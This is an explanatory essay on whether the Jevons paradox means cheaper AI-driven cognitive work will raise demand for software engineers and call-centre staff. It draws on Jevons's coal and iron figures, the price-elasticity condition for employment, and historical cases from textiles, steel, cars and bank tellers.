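# The Jevons paradox applied to AI: does cheaper cognitive work raise demand for software engineers and call-centre staff?

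## Jevons's coal and the question about engineers and call-centre staff

The Jevons paradox is the observation that people may use more of a resource in total after they learn to use it more efficiently. It is named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that better engines and furnaces would make Britain burn its coal faster. Since 2024 writers and executives have applied the idea to artificial intelligence. AI systems now write code and answer customers' questions, which makes both cheaper. Optimists, reasoning as Jevons did, expect companies to want so much more software and customer service that they will need more software engineers and call-centre staff. Pessimists often accept that demand will grow but expect machines to meet it. The outcome depends largely on the price elasticity of demand (the percentage by which the quantity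 bought rises when the price falls by one per cent) and on how much of the extra work still needs a person.

### Coal and Scottish iron

Jevons came from a family in the iron trade, and *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) recounts that his father's business as an iron merchant failed in 1848. By the 1860s British industry ran on coal, and Jevons argued that using it more efficiently would increase consumption. To equate economical use with lower consumption was "wholly a confusion of ideas", he wrote, and "the very contrary is the truth". He was responding to people who worried about the supply but expected engineers to make coal last by getting more work out of each ton. Engineers had plenty of room to improve, since a good steam engine of the time delivered about a sixth of the work its coal could in theory do.

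Jevons made an exception for household fires, about a third of British consumption, where families could burn less by giving up some comfort and the coal would stay in the ground. Industry was different. The coal a trade burns equals the number of works multiplied by the coal each one burns. If a blast furnace needs less coal for the same iron, profits rise and new capital enters the trade. The price of pig iron then falls, buyers want more of it, and in time the additional furnaces more than make up for the saving in each. Cheap iron also stimulates other industries that burn coal.

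Jevons read the history of the steam engine the same way. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it, so in Jevons's words, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Later engineers raised the work done per bushel of coal ten- or fifteen-fold in under a century, and each gain made new uses affordable. He expected further gains to increase the use of steamships and of the steam plough, which in 1865 cost about as much to run as horses. Economists would now call this latent demand, meaning demand for things that people go without today but would want at a lower price or after a shorter wait.

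His best numbers come from Scottish iron. Ironmasters had long blown cold air into their furnaces, and some cooled it with ice, because they believed cold air made better iron. When they switched to air hot enough to melt lead, the coal needed for a ton of cast iron fell from seven tons to two or two and a half.

| Scottish pig iron | 1830 | 1863 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal per ton of iron | 7 tons | 2 tons | down to 29 per cent |
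| Iron output | 37,500 tons | 1,160,000 tons | up 31-fold |
| Total coal for smelting | 262,500 tons | 2,320,000 tons | up 8.8-fold |

Jevons rounded the last figure to "tenfold", which is fair because the increase would be eleven-fold if each ton of iron took two and a half tons of coal instead of two. The row for iron matters most for the comparison with AI. Coal per ton of iron fell to two-sevenths of its earlier level, so output had to grow three and a half times just to keep total coal use level, and it grew 31 times. If Scotland had kept making 37,500 tons of iron a year, the hot blast would have cut its coal use to 75,000 tons.

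The table compares one place before and after, so it cannot show how much of the growth the hot blast caused. The writer Jevons quotes on the iron trade credited it only "in some part", and Jevons's own chapter mentions two other causes: Scotland's beds of blackband ironstone, an ore that let its works undercut English rivals, and the railways, which both carried and consumed iron. Researchers now often address this problem with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that got a new tool with the change over the same period in a group that did not. Jevons had no such comparison. He was right about the direction of coal use, but the shortage he feared never came because new mining techniques averted it, as Newport notes in *The Dark Side of the Jevons Paradox*.

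### From tons of coal to hours of work

Jevons applied his argument to labour before he applied it to coal. New machinery throws people out of work "for the moment", he wrote, but demand for the cheaper products grows until "the sphere of employment is greatly widened". His example was seamstresses, who he believed had often earned more since the sewing machine arrived. He gave no figures for them, so the passage illustrates the idea but does not test it.

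Energy economists have since quantified the idea as rebound, the share of an efficiency saving that extra demand uses up. *Empirical estimates of the direct rebound effect* (Sorrell, Dimitropoulos and Sommerville, 2009) describes the direct form, in which better efficiency makes heating or driving cheaper, so people do more of it and offset part of the saving. If a new car would save a driver 100 litres of petrol a year at the old mileage, but the driver covers more miles and burns 40 of those litres, the rebound is 40 per cent. Above 100 per cent, total use rises, which is the Jevons effect. This is far from automatic. *Perhaps we should try what works* (Alcott, 2010) cites estimates of 40 to 52 per cent for whole economies, but notes that some researchers put the figure above 100. Rebound for the Scottish furnaces would be about 1,200 per cent, but only if the hot blast caused all of the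 growth in iron output.

For employment, the resource is human work. A Jevons effect on jobs occurs when total human work in an occupation rises because each unit of output needs less of it. A rise in output alone is not enough. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, explains that better software tools lead to lower prices and better products, and if output grows enough, employment rises even though each unit takes less labour. As in the Scottish case, if engineers' labour productivity (output per worker or per hour) doubles, demand for software must more than double before more engineering hours are needed.

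Human work also differs from coal in a way that favours the pessimists. A hot-blast furnace still burned two tons of coal for every ton of iron, so more iron always meant more coal. When an AI system settles customers' queries without human help, more queries add no human work. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for the paradox. Demand must respond to price, and human skills must remain a necessary complement to what the machine does. Live translation software that replaces the interpreter at a public event fails the second condition, however many more events have translation as a result.

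People who cite Jevons on AI tend to conflate three outcomes: more output, more human work in total, and more jobs for beginners. Each can happen without the next. The consultant Stephan Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, expects more software and fewer developers. He argues that companies run short of good ideas before they run short of programmers, that AI raises each developer's output faster than demand grows, and that much of the new software will come from restaurant owners and teachers who never employed a developer and never will. Total work can also rise while beginners lose out, if firms give the extra work to experienced people. A firm's headcount, the number of people it employs, may hold steady or grow even as it hires far fewer new people. That matters most for junior engineers, meaning those early in their careers, though researchers define "junior" by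 different ages and job grades.

### Making software and running a call centre

A software team decides what a program should do. An engineer then writes the code, saves each change as a commit, and bundles related commits into a pull request, asking colleagues to accept them. A colleague reviews the pull request, automatic tests run, and the team eventually issues a release, the version that reaches users. The team then handles fault reports, security fixes and requests for changes, so a program needs work for as long as anyone relies on it.

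AI entered this process at the writing stage. A coding assistant suggests or explains code while a person writes it. A coding agent carries out a programming task with little supervision. It reads the existing code, edits files, runs the program and corrects what fails. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about programming with AI, thinks programmers are unusually lucky because they can make an agent test its own code, whereas a lawyer has no automatic way to check an AI-written brief for made-up material. But a program can pass its tests without being what the customer needed, and people still do much of the deciding and reviewing.

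Those human steps can become a bottleneck, limiting how much the whole process speeds up when other steps get faster. Suppose a new feature takes ten working days, three for writing code and seven for everything else. If an agent cuts the coding to a few hours, the feature still takes a little over seven days. Pass-through is the share of a gain at one stage that reaches the next, such as from faster coding to finished software, or from lower costs to lower prices. Jevons's argument holds only if a more efficient furnace leads to lower prices and lower prices raise demand.

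In a call centre the unit of work is the contact, one customer enquiry by phone, chat, email or message. Contacts usually wait in a queue, often behind a recorded menu, until a human agent is free. The wait depends on how many agents the company employs, and most companies employ as few as they can. Sarah Wang (2026) argues in *The internet ruined customer service. AI could save it* that managers treat service as a cost to minimise because an online shop can serve millions more customers with little extra effort, but can give each customer more attention only by adding staff. Customers therefore wait longer, and those who hang up or never call are the latent demand.

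Long before AI, companies cut that cost by offshoring, which moves work to outsourcing firms in lower-wage countries. Fortune (2026) puts call-centre pay in the Philippines at about $243 to $1,948 a month, against an average of $2,866 in the United States. Offshoring complicates the employment question, because a thousand new jobs in Manila may have moved there from Ohio without adding to the total amount of human work in the world.

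Some AI tools in call centres help a human agent during a contact, for instance by suggesting an answer. Others talk to the customer directly, and the fraction of contacts they resolve without a human agent is the automated share. Sarah Wang, whose venture capital firm invested in the AI service company Decagon, reports automated shares above 80 per cent among its customers. At 80 per cent, contacts must grow fivefold for people to handle as many as they did before automation. Human working hours would recover with somewhat less growth, because AI tends to take the easy enquiries and leave people the hard ones. McKenzie discusses this division with a co-founder of the service-software firm Intercom in *Your support rep is also trapped in this call*.

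### How the idea moved to AI

The claim about programmers came before the claim about computing power that made the paradox famous. In April 2024, Seth Godin, who writes on marketing, claimed in *Jevons paradox is not surprising* (2024) on Seth's Blog that demand for programmers goes up when AI learns to code. On 8 July, Willison (2024) set out the reasoning in *Jevons paradox*. Cheaper code might massively increase demand for custom software, and more customers could justify hiring an engineer because each engineer could deliver more value. He presented this as one possibility, but he was more confident in another post that day, adding that demand for custom software had exceeded supply almost since computers were invented.

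On 27 January 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote "Jevons paradox strikes again!" on social media. A week earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that matched leading American systems and had reportedly cost under $6 million to train. Investors feared that cheap AI would reduce the need for chips and data centres, and Nasdaq 100 futures fell by as much as 5 per cent (Bloom, *Jevons Paradox*, 2026). Nadella answered that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient. Within days NPR explained the concept to a general audience in *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025).

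In Nadella's claim, the equivalent of coal is AI itself, which Microsoft sells, whereas in Willison's it is engineers' time. Nadella could therefore be right even if employment fell, because a company that replaces its staff with AI buys more AI. The software executive Aaron Levie, whom Willison quoted in December 2025, applied the paradox to all knowledge work. He predicted that most AI use would go to projects nobody would otherwise have started, which leaves open how many people those projects will employ.

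Firms that sell AI for customer service took up the argument within a month of Nadella's post. One of them, Crescendo, published Tod Famous's *Jevons paradox foreshadows growth in the CX labor market* (2025) on its website on 26 February 2025. ("CX" stands for customer experience.) Famous supposed that AI doubles productivity, which halves the staff needed for the same service, and that companies respond by offering help around the clock, which he put at 150 per cent more labour. He concluded that the number of jobs would not change, but his figures imply 25 per cent more jobs, since half of 2.5 is 1.25. His inputs came from AI chatbots, and the result depends on the assumed doubling. If productivity rose fivefold, the same extension of hours would leave half the original number of jobs.

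Later versions of the argument rely more on experience, though still mostly that of interested parties. The head of Assembled, which makes software for support teams, told WorkOS that AI resolves 80 to 90 per cent of enquiries and that support teams are growing anyway, because customers write in much more often. In May 2026 GitLab, which sells tools to software developers, predicted "more software and builders than ever" while announcing cuts to its own workforce. Willison shares the hope but advised strong scepticism, since GitLab's business depends on the prediction being true.

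In July 2026 the technology chief of Zendesk, another seller of service software, cited Jevons when discussing a survey of customers that use its AI. *Better Contact Center AI Drives Interaction Volumes Up, Not Down, Finds Zendesk* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that these customers had automated 41 per cent of contacts on average. Their total contacts had about doubled, and they employed 3.5 per cent more human agents.

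## When cheaper work means more workers: the economic argument

Economists can state exactly how much demand must grow before cheaper work creates jobs. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), Bessen derived this condition to explain why textile mills, steelworks and car plants kept hiring for decades while machines reduced the labour needed for each unit.

### The condition

Suppose each engineer produces A units of software a year for a wage of w. If wages are the only cost and competition holds the price down to cost, a unit sells for w/A. At a price p, buyers want k × p^(−e) units, where k stands for the size of the market and e for the price elasticity of demand. Dividing the units sold by each engineer's output gives the number of engineers, L:

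L = k × w^(−e) × A^(e − 1)

A 1 per cent rise in productivity, A, cuts the engineers needed for each unit of software by 1 per cent, but it also cuts the price by 1 per cent, which raises sales by e per cent. Jobs therefore change by e − 1 per cent, and they grow only if e exceeds 1. In this simple case, everything buyers spend on software goes to engineers' pay, so at a fixed wage the number of engineers rises only if total spending rises. A lower price raises total spending only if e exceeds 1.

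If productivity rises by 50 per cent and the wage stays the same, the price falls by a third, and the effect on employment depends on e. The last column shows the same calculation for a gain of 20 per cent.

| Price elasticity | Software sold | Engineers employed | Rebound | Engineers, if the gain is 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 22 per cent | down 18 per cent | 45 per cent | down 9 per cent |
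| 1 | up 50 per cent | no change | 100 per cent | no change |
| 2 | up 125 per cent | up 50 per cent | 250 per cent | up 20 per cent |

If sales did not change, the 50 per cent gain would free a third of the engineers' hours. The rebound column shows the share of those hours that extra sales would fill. The smaller gain is probably more realistic. According to a review cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI usually raises productivity on a task by 15 to 30 per cent in real workplaces and by 20 to 60 per cent in controlled studies.

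A larger productivity gain makes the effect on jobs larger but does not change its direction. Bessen therefore argues that faster progress adds jobs sooner when demand is elastic, contrary to the common view that it must destroy more of them. Newport describes a popular fear that one programmer will do the work of five and companies will fire 80 per cent of their programmers. That would happen only if the elasticity of demand were zero. At 0.5 the loss would be 55 per cent, and at 2 companies would need five times as many programmers.

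The algebra does not determine the value of e for software. In *Jevons' Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers*, Jim Rutt, who spent his career building software companies, argues that it is high. He imagines a manufacturer with 50 employees that schedules production on a whiteboard and runs the shop floor from spreadsheets. If development cost a tenth as much, the firm could afford a program that collects data from its machines, tracks scrap by shift and fills in its compliance documents. Rutt also argues that software creates demand for more software, because a company that builds a customer database then wants reports, backups and a mobile version. By contrast, burning coal in a factory did not increase the accounting office's need for coal.

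In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree that demand for software is elastic, and contrast it with demand for food. Farm machinery shrank the agricultural workforce because people can eat only so much, whereas the quantity of software has grown a millionfold, and a modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code. They make an exception for consumer apps, which compete for a fairly fixed amount of attention. None of this measures e, and a high value today might not last. Bessen estimates that demand for cloth was elastic when cloth was expensive and became very inelastic once it was cheap.

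### When the price falls by less than the saving

Engineers' pay is only part of the price of software, which also covers servers, sales staff and, increasingly, AI. If engineers' pay is a share s of the price, a 1 per cent productivity gain lowers the price by only s per cent and raises sales by e × s per cent, where e is the price elasticity of demand. Each unit also needs 1 per cent less work, so jobs grow only if e is greater than 1/s. The elasticity must exceed 2 if engineers' pay is half the price, and 4 if it is a quarter.

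That rule is exact for small productivity gains but slightly overstates employment after large ones, because engineers' share of the price shrinks as their work gets cheaper. With a starting share of one half, a 50 per cent gain cuts the price by a sixth, compared with a third if engineers were the only cost. At an elasticity of 2, sales rise 44 per cent and firms employ 4 per cent fewer engineers. Employment would stay level only at an elasticity of about 2.2.

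The share can be small for a buyer such as Rutt's manufacturer. Besides writing the program, someone must specify it, bring it into use and deal with it when it breaks, and the firm employs nobody who can. Rutt calls this "the weakest link in the argument". He answers that a big enough fall in the cost of code would let the firm hire a part-time technical person, so its capacity to absorb software also depends on price. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which applies Jevons's reasoning to AI systems that check work, similarly argues that demand depends on the total cost of a usable check, and that fitting the AI into a workflow and reviewing its results can cost more than running it.

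The derivation also assumes that companies pass their full cost savings on to customers as lower prices. If a software company keeps the whole saving as profit, its price and sales do not change, and a 50 per cent productivity gain removes a third of the jobs whatever the elasticity. The same happens if engineers' pay rises by 50 per cent along with their output, because the cost per unit does not change. The owners or engineers would spend the extra money, but this would support employment only in other occupations.

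Pass-through works differently when a company writes software for its own use, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that most engineers work in-house at firms outside the software industry. The company is both producer and buyer, so it gets the whole saving at once. Demand for its engineers then depends on how many projects its managers approve that they would have turned down before.

Customers who call a company mostly spend time rather than money, so a lower cost per contact brings more contacts only if the company uses the saving to shorten the queue or open for longer. If it keeps the saving, customers notice no difference and call no more often. Bessen points out that speed and quality can also raise demand without any change in price, and a chatbot that answers at three in the morning offers both speed and availability. Human work still increases only if contacts grow by enough to more than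 offset the automated share.

### When some steps stay human

So far A has stood for an engineer's whole output, but AI speeds up some tasks far more than others. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law, a 1967 rule about computers with many processors, to people working with AI. If a step takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes x times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/x) times faster. If coding takes 40 per cent of an engineer's hours and AI reduces that time to zero, the other 60 per cent remains, so output per engineer rises to at most 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times its previous level.

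Even very fast tools are subject to this limit. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which deals with chip design, gives the example of a step that takes 20 per cent of the time and becomes 20 times faster. The whole process becomes 1.235 times faster, and an infinitely fast tool would raise that only to 1.25. For software, the limit depends on the share of time engineers spend coding. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 review that found estimates from 9 to 61 per cent, which would put the maximum speed-up at about 1.1 to 2.6 times.

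Supervising AI lowers the maximum gain further. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) models AI as a coworker that people must instruct and check, which takes hours they could otherwise spend doing the work themselves. If supervising agents took a tenth of the engineer's week in the example above, the maximum gain would fall from 1.67 to 1.43 times.

*Between Spark and Silicon* presents its calculation as a warning against extrapolating from one fast step. It notes that the fraction f grows when agents also speed up specification, debugging or checking, which raises the maximum gain. If AI made 80 per cent of the work free instead of 40, the maximum gain would be fivefold. The paper adds that steps in real projects overlap, so a faster step may not bring the finishing date forward at all. Overlap matters less for employment, which depends on total hours worked.

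People who save time on one task may do the others better, an effect that Amdahl's law leaves out because it treats the remaining work as fixed. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models this effect. A job consists of several tasks, and the value of the output is the quality of each task multiplied together. One bad task can therefore ruin the whole, as the failure of a rubber O-ring destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example of a worker who spreads ten hours evenly over five tasks until a machine takes over two of them. The worker then has three hours and twenty minutes for each remaining task instead of two hours. Because the qualities multiply, total output rises even if the machine does its two tasks only half as well as the worker did. The model assumes that quality grows in proportion to time,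 which is generous, because an engineer who spends two-thirds longer reviewing a piece of code will rarely review it two-thirds better.

A ceiling on productivity gains limits job losses when demand is weak and job growth when demand is strong. With the gain capped at 1.67 times, firms would still need 60 per cent of their engineers even if sales did not grow. At a demand elasticity of 0.5 they would employ 23 per cent fewer people, and at 2, 67 per cent more. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) makes the case for limited job losses by separating the work of producing a first version from the work of judging whether it is right. When people's share of the first kind of work falls by 10 per cent, total human labour falls by 7.5 per cent in one example occupation and 5.7 per cent in another. The paper holds output fixed, so these figures leave out any growth in demand.

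### What plays the part of coal

Jevons measured the use of coal. People who apply his argument to AI disagree about which resource to measure, and much of their dispute about jobs comes from that.

Nadella treats AI computing as the coal. Schmidt attributes a stronger version to the writer Carlos Perez, who thinks the paradox holds for computing power and data centres but not for developers. The figures for AI use fit the claim about computing power well. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to nearly every major company's models. The price of a given quality of AI fell by about 70 per cent a year. Weekly use rose from 12 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, nearly 14,000 times as many.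 At that rate the price would have fallen to about a twenty-fifth of its starting level over the same period, so use grew far faster than the price fell. Programming made up half of the tokens that the marketplace sorts by purpose.

OpenRouter's customers switch models easily and are not typical of all buyers, but its volume grew no faster than the token volume Google reports. The two trends make a Jevons effect for AI computing hard to doubt, but they do not give a clean estimate of elasticity because new products also drove the growth, including coding agents, which had become some of OpenRouter's largest users.

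As with Nadella's claim, such an effect could occur whether the number of engineers rises or falls. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on tokens, accepts that cheaper AI will spread through the economy but lists unemployment among the risks that outweigh the benefit of lower prices. The marketplace data cannot show whether engineers are directing more agents or being replaced by them.

Schmidt suggests that the resource is ideas. Every new steam engine needed someone to run it, so engines, coal use and operators increased together. In his version, the software department is the engine that turns a company's ideas into programs, and AI lets the person with the idea run that engine alone. If companies run short of ideas first, as he claims, then e is low, because cheaper programming would bring few new projects. Bain sees the same danger in *The Rise of the AI Development Life Cycle*,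 since engineers who deliver code five times faster help a company only if its business teams generate demand at the same pace.

Demand for software that people make for themselves could be extremely elastic and still create no work for engineers. Schmidt has used AI to help him build a newsletter tool, a system for managing his coaching clients and several smaller utilities, each for a single user. He built some of them instead of subscribing to a commercial product, so do-it-yourself software can take customers from companies that employ engineers as well as add to the total amount of software. This is one person's experience, so it doesn't show how common such substitution is.

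In *Jevons Inversion*, David Jayatillake argues that these new builders might be anyone competent with Excel, since such people already understand data and conditions and can now describe a small program to an agent, test it and throw it away after one use. Such a program avoids some large costs of commercial software because it needs no documentation, sales staff or capacity for thousands of users. Jayatillake expects demand to fall for application developers who do similar work at company after company, but to last for people who build databases, compilers and security-critical systems. He thinks there are fewer of those jobs than there are software engineers today. Counting the new builders, he expects the world to have more software engineers than ever, though most will not think of themselves as engineers.

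### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these critics mistake one part of an engineer's job for the whole. They divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something a team can vouch for. AI has already reduced the work of building. They argue that the other two parts are harder to reduce, for reasons that better models alone will not remove.

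Deciding what to build is hard because a team must weigh users' needs, market demand, the organisation's priorities and sometimes regulation. AI can take over some of those decisions. But once every competitor can delegate a decision to AI, making it well no longer gives a company an advantage, and people move on to harder ones. Since software keeps growing more complex, Narayanan and Kapoor see no limit to this process. Delivering software involves testing, maintenance and accountability, since somebody must answer for a payment system that loses money. Deciding and delivering both require engineers to understand the code, the business and the setting in which the program runs, which takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine future engineers working like crane operators, who control the machine that does the lifting.

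Narayanan and Kapoor use history to answer the prediction that people will make their own software. Promoters of FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, all decades-old programming languages, hoped each would let ordinary people do without programmers, but none did. Narayanan and Kapoor think the obstacle was the judgement needed to make good decisions and take responsibility for them, not the syntax. They also cite SWE-chat, a set of records of open-source developers' work with coding agents. Only 44 per cent of the code that agents wrote survived into the developers' commits, and commits that developers made without supervising the agent introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of commits written by humans alone. The developers volunteered to log their work, so the figures may not represent the profession.

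Narayanan and Kapoor are less sure about self-made software than about their other points. To the idea that lawyers might write legal software, they respond "Maybe. But we'll bet against it", and they allow that the dispute may be partly about who counts as a software engineer. Their confidence about accountability depends partly on societies choosing to keep people responsible through law and professional norms, which they argue is possible even if AI becomes technically able to work alone. That is a reason to think human control could last, but firms under pressure to cut costs may push against it.

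The work that AI cannot take over keeps engineers necessary, but it also limits how far the price of software can fall, and the optimists rely on that fall to raise demand. Where coding takes 9 per cent of the time, making it free lowers the labour cost of a program by 9 per cent, which is too little to cause a boom at any plausible elasticity of demand. For the number of engineers to grow, AI must save enough work to lower prices noticeably, buyers must respond strongly, and people must still do a good part of the remaining work.

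The human parts of the job might also grow. Fortune (2026) describes a slide, shown by Narayanan at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, that depicts the job as a hamburger, with deciding and delivering as the buns and executing as the patty. With AI, the patty shrinks and the buns grow. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make the weaker claim that AI has left deciding and delivering largely unchanged. If so, each program needs fewer hours of work, and employment depends on selling more programs. If deciding and delivering grow instead, because faster coding leaves more to specify and check, each program may need nearly as much human work as before, and its price would hardly fall.

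All of this assumes that people and AI cannot easily substitute for each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is separate from the price elasticity of demand. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* gives the example of an occupation that produces ten reports from equal amounts of technology and human skill. If the technology becomes twice as effective, output rises to about 13.3 reports when the substitution elasticity is 0.5 and to about 14.8 when it is 5. At 0.5, even unlimited technology could not raise output beyond 20 reports without more human work. Narayanan and Kapoor judge the substitution elasticity for software engineers to be low, but they give no number.

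### Pay, and the last human step

The condition e > 1 concerns the number of workers and takes their wage as given, so pay can fall in an occupation that is growing. Gans explains why in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, drawing on the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder and fewer people qualify for it, so wages can rise while employment falls. If software instead takes over the expert part of a job, more people can do the rest, so employment can rise while wages fall. Autor (2026), in *LAIbor Economics*, gives ride-hailing as an example of the second case, because phone navigation meant drivers no longer had to know a city. Coding agents could do the same to programming if they let people with little training build acceptable software. A large increase in such jobs would still count as a Jevons effect,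 even if wages fell.

Wages can also rise while labour's share of the economy's income falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models a whole economy that acquires more AI. In the model, wages rise if the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is below about 3, but labour's share falls if it is above 1, so both happen between those values.

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the hopeful case in a line Gans quotes: "If you automate 90 percent of the job, then everyone does the 10 percent". By Amdahl's law, each person could then produce up to ten times as much. But everyone keeps working only if buyers want ten times as much, and Gans points out that lawyers in that position might have less legal work to share out.

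The formula stops applying at 100 per cent automation because it assumes that every unit of output needs at least a little human time. With e above 1, it gives more jobs for every rise in productivity, but once AI does every step, extra demand adds no human work. Bessen states this limit and restricts his analysis to the ten or twenty years after 2019, partly because he thought AI might later replace people completely in many more occupations.

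The change could be abrupt. Imas supposes that automating one more task costs a firm $10 million. If 19 other tasks still need a person, the firm saves some of that person's time, but if this is the last task done by a person, it saves the whole salary. Firms therefore have the strongest reason to automate when little human work is left, and jobs with few tasks are the most exposed. A call-centre agent who only resets passwords is more exposed than an engineer who talks to clients, designs systems and takes responsibility for failures.

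Even before AI can do a whole job, it can undo the benefit of strong demand by filling the posts that growth creates. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers apply for the same posts as people. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the simple condition implies more jobs, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points and 21.6 fewer people had work, 13 of them because firms hired less and the rest because of layoffs. At elasticities of 4 and 8, unemployment rose by only 0.7 and 0.3 points. These numbers come from the model's assumptions and do not predict any real labour market. AI ended up with about a third of the work in every case, and people kept their jobs only where firms grew fast enough to take on both.

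## What happened to earlier occupations whose work became cheaper

Economists can test the elasticity condition on occupations whose work became cheaper long ago. The longest records come from American manufacturing, where rising productivity added jobs for decades and then began to eliminate them.

### Cloth, steel and cars

During the nineteenth century, output per American cotton worker rose nearly thirtyfold, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. If the mills' share of the market stayed the same, they needed more than three times as much labour by the end of the century. Bessen found similar growth in steel after American firms adopted the Bessemer process in 1856, and in cars after Henry Ford introduced the assembly line in 1913.

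Employment eventually fell in all three industries, even as productivity kept rising. In 1958 American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers, and the steel industry over 500,000. By 2011 the mills employed 16,000 and the steel industry 100,000. Some of those jobs were lost to imports, mostly from the 1980s on in steel and from the mid-1990s on in textiles. Bessen attributes most of the decline to technology combined with a change in demand, which he measured by estimating the price elasticity of demand at the start and end of the period his data cover.

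| Price elasticity of demand | Cotton cloth | Steel | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.13 (1810) | 3.49 (1860) | 6.77 (1910) |
| Late | 0.02 (1995) | 0.16 (1982) | 0.15 (2007) |

In 1810, when e was above 1, a 1 per cent productivity gain would have added about 1.1 per cent to employment in cotton. Bessen (2026) writes in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* that by the mid-twentieth century "closets were full". In 1995 a 1 per cent productivity gain would have reduced employment by nearly 1 per cent, because cheaper cloth brought almost no extra sales.

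His explanation draws on the French economist Jules Dupuit, who observed in 1844 that people value different uses of the same good differently. They value a first set of clothes, for example, much more than cloth curtains. When cloth is expensive, most uses cost more than they are worth, so a price cut adds many new ones. Once cloth is cheap, people already buy it for nearly everything they want it for, so further price cuts add few.

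In a simple version of the model, the values of different uses follow an exponential distribution, with many low-value uses and progressively fewer high-value ones. If m is the average value of a use, the elasticity of demand at price p is p/m. Employment therefore peaks when the price has fallen to m, where the elasticity is 1. If the price starts at four times m and wages hold steady, successive doublings of productivity take employment from 20 per cent of its peak to 74 per cent, then to the peak, then down to 82, 53 and 30 per cent.

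At that peak, people buy only 37 per cent of the cloth they would take if it were free. Jobs can therefore start to disappear while most potential demand is still unmet. In this model, the long list of unwritten programs that optimists about software often cite does not guarantee that e is above 1.

Bessen calls his elasticities very rough. His model tracks the rise and fall of employment closely, partly because it uses actual figures for productivity, imports and working hours and estimates only demand. Rising incomes also increased sales, but he argues that prices mattered more, because income per head rose thirtyfold between 1810 and 2011 while output per hour in cotton rose more than 800-fold.

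### Bank tellers and cash machines

Politicians have used bank tellers to argue both sides of the question. In 2011 Barack Obama cited the cash machine as an example of technology that lets businesses manage with far fewer workers (Conversable Economist, *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers*, 2015). Vice-President J. D. Vance has since told an interviewer that America has more tellers than it had when the cash machine arrived.

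The first American cash machine opened on Long Island in 1969, and banks had installed about 100,000 by 1990 and 400,000 by 2015. *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, puts the number of tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 in 2010. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 526,750 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and 607,960, at or near the peak, in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*. The number fell to 423,570 in May 2020 and 339,200 in 2025, according to the bureau's *Tellers*, which projects a further 13 per cent fall by 2035. Vance's comparison may be literally true, but it leaves out the 44 per cent decline since 2007.

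The usual explanation for the rise in bank teller jobs is a Jevons effect. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, quotes Autor's figures for 1988 to 2004, when tellers per branch fell by more than a third and urban branches increased by more than 40 per cent.

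Those figures imply a 7 per cent fall in teller jobs, because the number of branches would have to grow by 50 per cent, rather than 40, to offset a one-third cut in tellers per branch. Cheaper branches were also only part of the reason for the expansion, since in the same years the government relaxed the rules on where banks could open them. The clearest growth in official counts of tellers, 15 per cent between 2002 and 2007, came after cash machines were already widespread. Tellers are therefore good evidence that a machine can take over much of a job without destroying it, but weaker evidence that the machine created jobs.

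Oks blames the later decline on smartphones. Cash machines did some of a teller's tasks inside a branch that customers still visited, but banking apps removed the reason to visit. Branch numbers fit his account, having fallen by about 20,000 since their 2010 peak of more than 90,000. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan (2025) found in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* that banks closed branches fastest where customers move their money in search of better interest rates. These customers tend to be younger, better educated and quick to adopt mobile banking.

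But closures on that scale would have removed only about 22 per cent of teller jobs, half of the actual fall. The remaining branches also employ fewer tellers, partly because of cash machines. Business Insider's *Bye bye, bank tellers* reports that the share of deposits JPMorgan Chase customers made with a teller fell from 90 per cent in 2007 to 42 per cent in 2014. By then, customers made 48 per cent of deposits at cash machines and only 10 per cent by phone. These figures cover one bank and stop in 2014, but they suggest that cash machines, which people credit with saving teller jobs, later helped to replace tellers.

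People looking for teller jobs have lost more opportunities than the fall in employment suggests. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the fall in teller employment since 2010 at nearly 30 per cent, a smaller drop than official counts imply, and the fall in job postings at almost two-thirds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 26,800 openings a year, all to replace tellers who leave.

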